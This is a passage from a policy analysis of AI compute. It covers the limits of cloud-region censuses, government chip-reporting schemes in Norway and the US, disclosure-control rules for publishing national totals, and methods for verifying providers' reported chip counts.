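| 24 countries can train AI models | Yes, for large models | Holds for small models, unknown for large ones |
| American companies have 72% of their AI regions abroad | Yes, if read as a share of chips | The share of chips abroad is probably much lower |
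| AI regions grew from 101 to 132 in about 14 months | Yes, if read as growth in capacity | Greatly understates growth |

The safest finding in a region census is that none of the providers it covers offers accelerators in a country, because the number customers can rent from them there is then known to be zero. The finding is limited by the list of providers, since a local company outside the census may still rent out GPUs.

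Unknown quantities also don't affect which chip type is the newest in a region, because that is a maximum rather than a sum. This is the information somebody needs to test software on an H100 without sending data abroad.

The share of regions abroad is a much less reliable guide to where the chips are. At the end of 2024, American companies had 24 AI regions at home and 63 in other countries. If the domestic regions were on average 5.4 times as large, as Amazon's were in Liu's count, about a third of the companies' cloud chips would be abroad, even though 72 percent of their regions are. A foreign government that relied on the 72 percent would greatly overestimate how much American-owned computing is outside the United States.

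Chinese companies ran 39 of the 132 AI regions, or 30 percent, but Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and includes private clusters, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a sixfold gap is hard to explain unless Chinese companies' regions have much less computing power than American ones.

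A region count is weakest at measuring growth. The number of AI regions rose by 31 percent between the two censuses, partly because the second covered more providers and chip types. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would be about fourfold over the 14 months between the censuses. If the public cloud grew at a similar rate, most of the new capacity was in regions that already had AI chips, where the census would have recorded no change.

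### Would quantities amplify the pattern?

After their interviews, Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that including quantities would probably amplify the main patterns in their census. This is convincing for some of the patterns they describe but wrong for at least one.

Unknown chip counts are unlikely to overturn the American lead in advanced chips. In 2023 the United States had 18 A100 regions and China had nine, so China could have matched the American total only if its regions held twice as many A100s on average. The experts expected American regions to be the larger ones. The lead in H100s is even harder to overturn, because the only H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands, and it would have needed eight times as many H100s as the average American one to match the American total.

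China had more GPU-enabled regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but the same expert opinion suggests that the American regions had more computing power in total. If the chips were equally powerful, a quarter more GPUs per region on average would have been enough to put the United States ahead. American regions also had better chips, so the margin needed would be smaller. The national estimates leave little doubt that the United States was ahead.

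The V100 is harder to judge. China offered it in 19 regions and the United States in 17, so the United States would have had more V100s in total if its regions held 12 percent more of them on average. The experts interviewed gave conflicting hints. They thought that American regions had more of any given GPU, but also that Chinese regions might have extra V100s to make up for the chip's weakness. China may compensate for quality with quantity, but the interviews aren't enough to establish that.

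In the census, the United States and China together also had almost as many GPU-enabled regions as the rest of the world, 49 against 52. Their share is larger when measured by quantity. Epoch AI estimates that they have about 82 percent of AI computing power, compared with 49 percent of the regions. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power is American, so China is a distant second on these estimates, although the two countries look roughly equal in the region count.

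The divide between richer and poorer countries would probably widen as well, since providers have little reason to build a super unit where few developers work. This is likely true of the groups as a whole but not of every country in them. India was in the Compute North because of one A100 region, while Switzerland was in the Compute South with one V100 region. Nobody outside the companies knows which of those two regions had more computing power.

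The interviews don't help with the countries in the middle either. Singapore had five GPU-enabled regions, and Japan and South Korea had four each. But Japan led in regions offering the A100, with three to Singapore's two and South Korea's one. The random example based on Liu's racks suggests that a country with one more region than another is only slightly more likely than not to have more chips. An investor or official who relied on such a ranking would be relying mostly on how providers happen to draw their regions.

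### Chips that the census never covers

Even exact chip counts for every region would leave out private clusters, and the 2023 census would also have left out custom chips. These separate gaps can shift a country's result in different directions.

The 2023 census left out custom chips because the researchers looked up only five Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. Even a perfect count of those five GPUs would therefore miss a large part of what Google and Amazon have built for themselves. The omission matters most for Google, which has most of its computing power in TPUs. Later censuses have largely closed this gap by adding other accelerators to their lists, but they still don't include quantities.

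A census of cloud regions leaves out private clusters, however detailed and precise it is. Meta, for example, owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than a tenth of the world total, but the census would record none of them because Meta runs no general public cloud. Much of this private capacity is American, so including it would probably increase the American lead.

For China the effect could be large in the other direction. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates smuggling separately at each step. The two estimates substantially overlap. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power and mostly end up in private clusters, as one of the census's experts expected, exact figures from every Chinese cloud provider would still miss about a third of the country's total.

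A private cluster can also become public. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that an owner may rent out a cluster it built for itself once the hardware is no longer new and internal demand has fallen. The region would then have thousands more chips for rent, even though no new chips had been delivered.

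## How governments could obtain the numbers

A government could remove much of this uncertainty by ordering companies to report how many AI chips they have and where. It already knows the count for machines it pays for. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a publicly funded supercomputer, has 6,128 H200s, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. For commercial cloud regions, a government would need to create a legal duty to report. Norway and the United States have both tried similar requirements, but neither asked for the number of AI chips in a region.

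### Reporting in confidence

Governments could require companies to report their chip counts in confidence. That would be enough for officials who enforce export controls or plan a power grid, but it wouldn't help customers, researchers or other governments. Companies would probably resist this less than a duty to publish, since most of their reasons for secrecy apply only to published figures. A competitor or landowner can't use a figure that stays inside a ministry.

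The US government may already have some of the numbers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of large clusters. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies that were developing, or planned to develop, the most capable AI models. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, describes the survey as collecting information that the order required. Outsiders still have to estimate the size of those companies' clusters.

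### Norway's register

Norway requires data centre operators to register with Nkom, its telecoms regulator. It claims to be the first European country with a national register, according to the trade publication DCD. The rules took effect on January 1, 2025, and existing operators had until July 1 to comply. They apply to companies that sell data centre services and to anyone running a data centre with more than 0.5 megawatts of subscribed power, enough for a few hundred H100s. According to Nkom's slides for the Data Center Forum, the rules cover companies' internal data centres but not those of the military or police.

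The regulation *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024) lists 11 items that data centre operators must register, but the number and type of chips are not among them. The items include the location of an operator's data centres, the services it offers, its subscribed power and the share of power it expects to use for mining cryptocurrency. Operators must report changes within two weeks and risk fines of up to 5 percent of turnover if they break the rules.

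The question about mining helps to set an upper limit on the number of AI chips, because the specialised machines that mine Bitcoin can't run AI models. In *Nkom-rapport*, Sævold (2026) reports an official estimate that Norwegian data centres used 3.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Nine of them used about 1.5 terawatt-hours for mining. The remaining 1.8 terawatt-hours average 205 megawatts, enough to run about 150,000 H100s at SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.37 kilowatts each. The true number is presumably much lower, since ordinary servers use much of that electricity.

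A year after the register's deadline, *Se kartet* (Sævold, 2026) still found no complete official overview of Norway's data centres. Norway has since tightened its rules, and from July 1, 2026, operators must be able to give the authorities information about their customers (Sævold, 2026, *Skjerper sikkerhetskrav*). This could reveal whether one tenant uses a whole building.

In November the government went further and announced a licensing scheme, with requirements due by autumn 2027. The state grid company has stopped reserving capacity for new data centres until August 1, 2027 at the latest (Norway's News in English, *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies*, 2026). Operators can currently open a data centre as soon as they have registered, but a licence can come with conditions. Work on the requirements has only begun, so the government could still require a chip count.

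### Large clusters in the United States

Biden's order came closest to requiring a chip count, because it covered each cluster's total computing power, which converts directly into H100e. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would have sent follow-up questions after each notification, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

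The rule covered clusters capable of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second, with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. The order had set the network threshold at 100, Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, points out. At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, the computing threshold works out at

$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500\ \text{H100s}$$

At 16-bit speed, the reporting threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. A region with 40,000 H100s would not have appeared in the reports, and neither would one with 200,000 split into five separate clusters of 40,000. The threshold suited the rule's purpose, which was to find out who had the hardware to develop the most powerful models, but the reports would have covered only a few of the world's cloud regions.

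President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the proposed rule as never finalised.

### Chip limits by country

In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It capped chip imports for Tier 2, which contained most of the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a country could get a higher cap by reaching an understanding with the US government, and a provider could get one by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting.

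The basic cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. To enforce it, officials would have needed a running total of exports to each country. That total would have left out small orders, which were exempt, and chips already in the country.

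Another part of the rule would have revealed more. A large cloud company could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if it kept no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. To check this, officials would have needed a breakdown of the company's computing power by country, which outsiders lack when they try to divide a company total.

BIS never put the system into practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the technology news site BTW Media. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a new rule meant to rescind parts of the old one, but withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Licensing decisions under the draft would have depended on how much computing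 power a company intended to acquire, according to a Fudan University analysis. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

### The bills of 2026

Newer American proposals mainly address data centres' effects on their surroundings. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would again omit sites below the threshold, each of which could run up to about 36,000 H100s.

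The Data Center Oversight Act followed in October. It would make the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres. This would include their ownership, energy and water use, and any non-disclosure agreements with officials (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. Publishing the owners and these agreements would make it easier to match buildings to cloud regions.

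Neither article mentions accelerator counts among the required information. The first bill covers the "full range of environmental impacts", and making chips also uses energy and water, so the Environmental Protection Agency could conceivably ask for the counts under that bill. But companies would probably claim that the counts were confidential.

| Measure | Level | Closest figure to a chip count | Status in December 2026 |
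|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's register | Operator and site | Subscribed power | In force |
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 | Company and cluster | Total computing power | Order revoked, rule never finalised |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Country, with some limits per company | Computing power of exported chips | Not enforced |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Site above 50 MW | Environmental impacts | Bill |
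| Data Center Oversight Act | Site | Energy use | Bill |

### When a national total exposes one company

Statistics offices usually protect companies by publishing only totals. This works poorly for cloud regions, because many countries have so few. In the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 14 of the 30 countries with GPU-enabled regions had only one. The total number of Nvidia GPUs that the six providers in the census offered in Brazil, for example, would have been the count for a single region.

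Another eight countries had two cloud regions. If different companies ran them, each could subtract its own chip count from the national total to get the other's. Exact totals would therefore have exposed a region's count, to the public or to a competitor, in up to 22 of the 30 countries.

Even with more companies, a total can give away the largest one's figure. Many statistics offices use a dominance rule to prevent this, as an alternative to the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if the $n$ largest contributors make up more than $k$ percent of it:

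$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n > \frac{k}{100}\,X$$

Here $X$ is the total and $x_1$ is the largest contribution. Suppose an office sets $n$ at 2 and $k$ at 85, and four cloud companies have 40,000, 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 chips in a country. The two largest have 47,000 of the 50,000 chips, or 94 percent, so the office withholds the total. If the four companies instead had 16,000, 14,000, 11,000 and 9,000, the two largest would have 60 percent and the office could publish it.

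The office may then have to withhold other figures. Suppose it publishes a total of 90,000 for this country and two neighbours, along with the neighbours' totals of 30,000 and 10,000. Anyone can subtract to find the missing 50,000, so the office has to withhold one of the neighbours' totals as well.

It could instead publish a less exact figure. The table compares four methods for a country with a single region of 20,000 chips.

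| Method | What the public would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Nothing | Nearly half of the countries in the 2023 census would be blank |
| Size bands | 10,000 to 99,999 | National totals are imprecise |
| Two-year delay | The exact count from two years ago | The figure is out of date |
| Grouping countries | A total for several countries | Readers can't tell the countries apart |

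Delay would reduce accuracy most in a growing region. If the region's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate Epoch AI gives, a two-year-old count would show only about 15 percent of current capacity. The old count could still be useful for research on how the cloud spread.

Grouping countries would suit South America, where Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one GPU-enabled region in 2023. But if one company ran most of those regions, or had nearly all the chips, the combined total would fail the dominance rule too. A combined total would also be useless to a Brazilian official who wanted to know whether Brazil had enough chips for its rules on AI training to matter.

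Size bands are probably the best compromise. A competitor who sees "10,000 to 99,999" could still misjudge the count several-fold, but a government or customer can tell 200 chips from 200,000. An office could also set the boundaries at useful thresholds. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so a boundary at 3,000 H100e would show which regions have roughly enough computing power for such a run. If a company agrees to publish an exact count, as Amazon did for Project Rainier, the office wouldn't need a band.

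### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use airlines to check passengers and banks to detect money laundering. Among other roles, providers would keep records of how much computing each customer uses. AI developers' own reports may be unreliable, they argue, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Providers already collect billing data and basic technical information on how customers use their hardware.

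Their proposal would not produce regional chip counts by itself, because it focuses on who owns and operates data centres and how customers use computing, not on where the buildings are or how many chips they hold. But a provider that can record each customer's usage can also count its own hardware. A count is also less intrusive, since it normally reveals nothing about customers unless one tenant dominates the region.

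The first objection is cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), a business group's response to the proposed cluster rule, called quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones. Reporting chip counts annually would do little harm. If a region's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it rises by about 60 percent in six months, an error that is small compared with the uncertainty in outsiders' estimates. Counting should also cost little, because providers already have the figures. Six companies, three American and three Chinese, could report nearly all the AI regions in the census, since they ran 126 of the 132 at the end of 2024.

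Leaks are a more serious concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of regulating AI through computing power. A government database of every provider's counts would attract spies and competitors, and a single breach could expose them all. The authority could limit the damage by collecting regional totals without building addresses and by storing ranges where it doesn't need exact numbers.

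Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation. A census of cloud regions could follow this advice and still provide some information about small regions, which outsiders know least about. If every region above 1,000 H100e had to report and everyone complied, any region missing from the list would have 1,000 or fewer. Norway's incomplete overview and the low response to the EU's data centre reporting suggest that compliance can't be assumed.

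A reporting duty could also put companies from one country at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments and drive AI development to countries with weaker rules. They think their scheme would need to be international to succeed. A duty to report chip counts seems less likely to drive companies away, because it wouldn't restrict what customers do. A government can most easily demand figures for regions on its own territory. The United States could ask American providers for counts in all their regions, but other governments might not want it to know more about their infrastructure than they know themselves.

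### Checking a reported count

A company might overstate its chips to qualify for a subsidy, or understate them to stay below a legal limit. Inspectors can detect exaggeration fairly cheaply. Suppose a provider reports 20,000 chips in a region and lists the 2,500 servers that contain them. An inspector picks $m$ servers at random and asks to see each one. If a fraction $f$ of the listed servers don't exist, the chance of finding at least one missing is

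$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

If 5 percent of the chips a provider reports don't exist, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent don't exist, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. The proposed US rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence. The Federal Register quotes the act as allowing inspection of companies' "premises or property", so the legal power to make such checks has existed for at least some purposes.

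This method doesn't find chips that the provider left off the list. To look for those, inspectors would have to choose rooms at random instead of list entries, and they might not know about every building. Employees might know about the buildings that inspectors miss. IAPS, a research institute on AI policy, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that company staff and third parties also be able to report voluntarily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly includes whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways of checking that countries keep to rules on AI.

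Electricity data can also reveal undeclared chips. An official with access to meter readings can see a site's power use directly, whereas Cottier and Bye inferred it from cooling equipment for Huawei's campus at Horinger. If a provider declares 5,000 H100s at a site that uses 50 megawatts, the declared chips account for only about 7 megawatts. The remaining 43 megawatts could be powering ordinary servers or more than 30,000 undeclared H100s. The official could use the reading to decide where to send an inspector, and separate meters for the AI halls would narrow the range. Overstated counts are easier to spot, because a site that uses 20 megawatts can't be running 100,000 H100s at full power.

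Governments could also check a company's regional reports against its chip purchases. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which is fairly practical because so few companies make them. If the registry showed that a provider had bought a million chips but its regional reports added up to 800,000, the provider would have to explain the other 200,000, which might be in storage, retired or resold. But this check can't detect a provider that reports 10,000 of its Virginia chips as being in São Paulo, since the total stays the same.

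Location checks could detect that. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the time $t$ until the reply arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance $d$ from the server has an upper limit:

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in São Paulo gets an answer from a chip within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away and can't be in Virginia. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays. The method suits a regional count because it can usually identify the region without revealing the building.

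Interest in the technique comes mainly from efforts to stop chip smuggling. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. That December, Nvidia described optional software that data centre operators can install to monitor their GPUs, including their location. Because it is optional, the software can confirm only the chips that a provider is willing to declare. Even mandatory checks would give only a minimum count if older chips lacked the feature or some chips were offline. Officials would then need the purchase records to work out how many chips the checks had missed.
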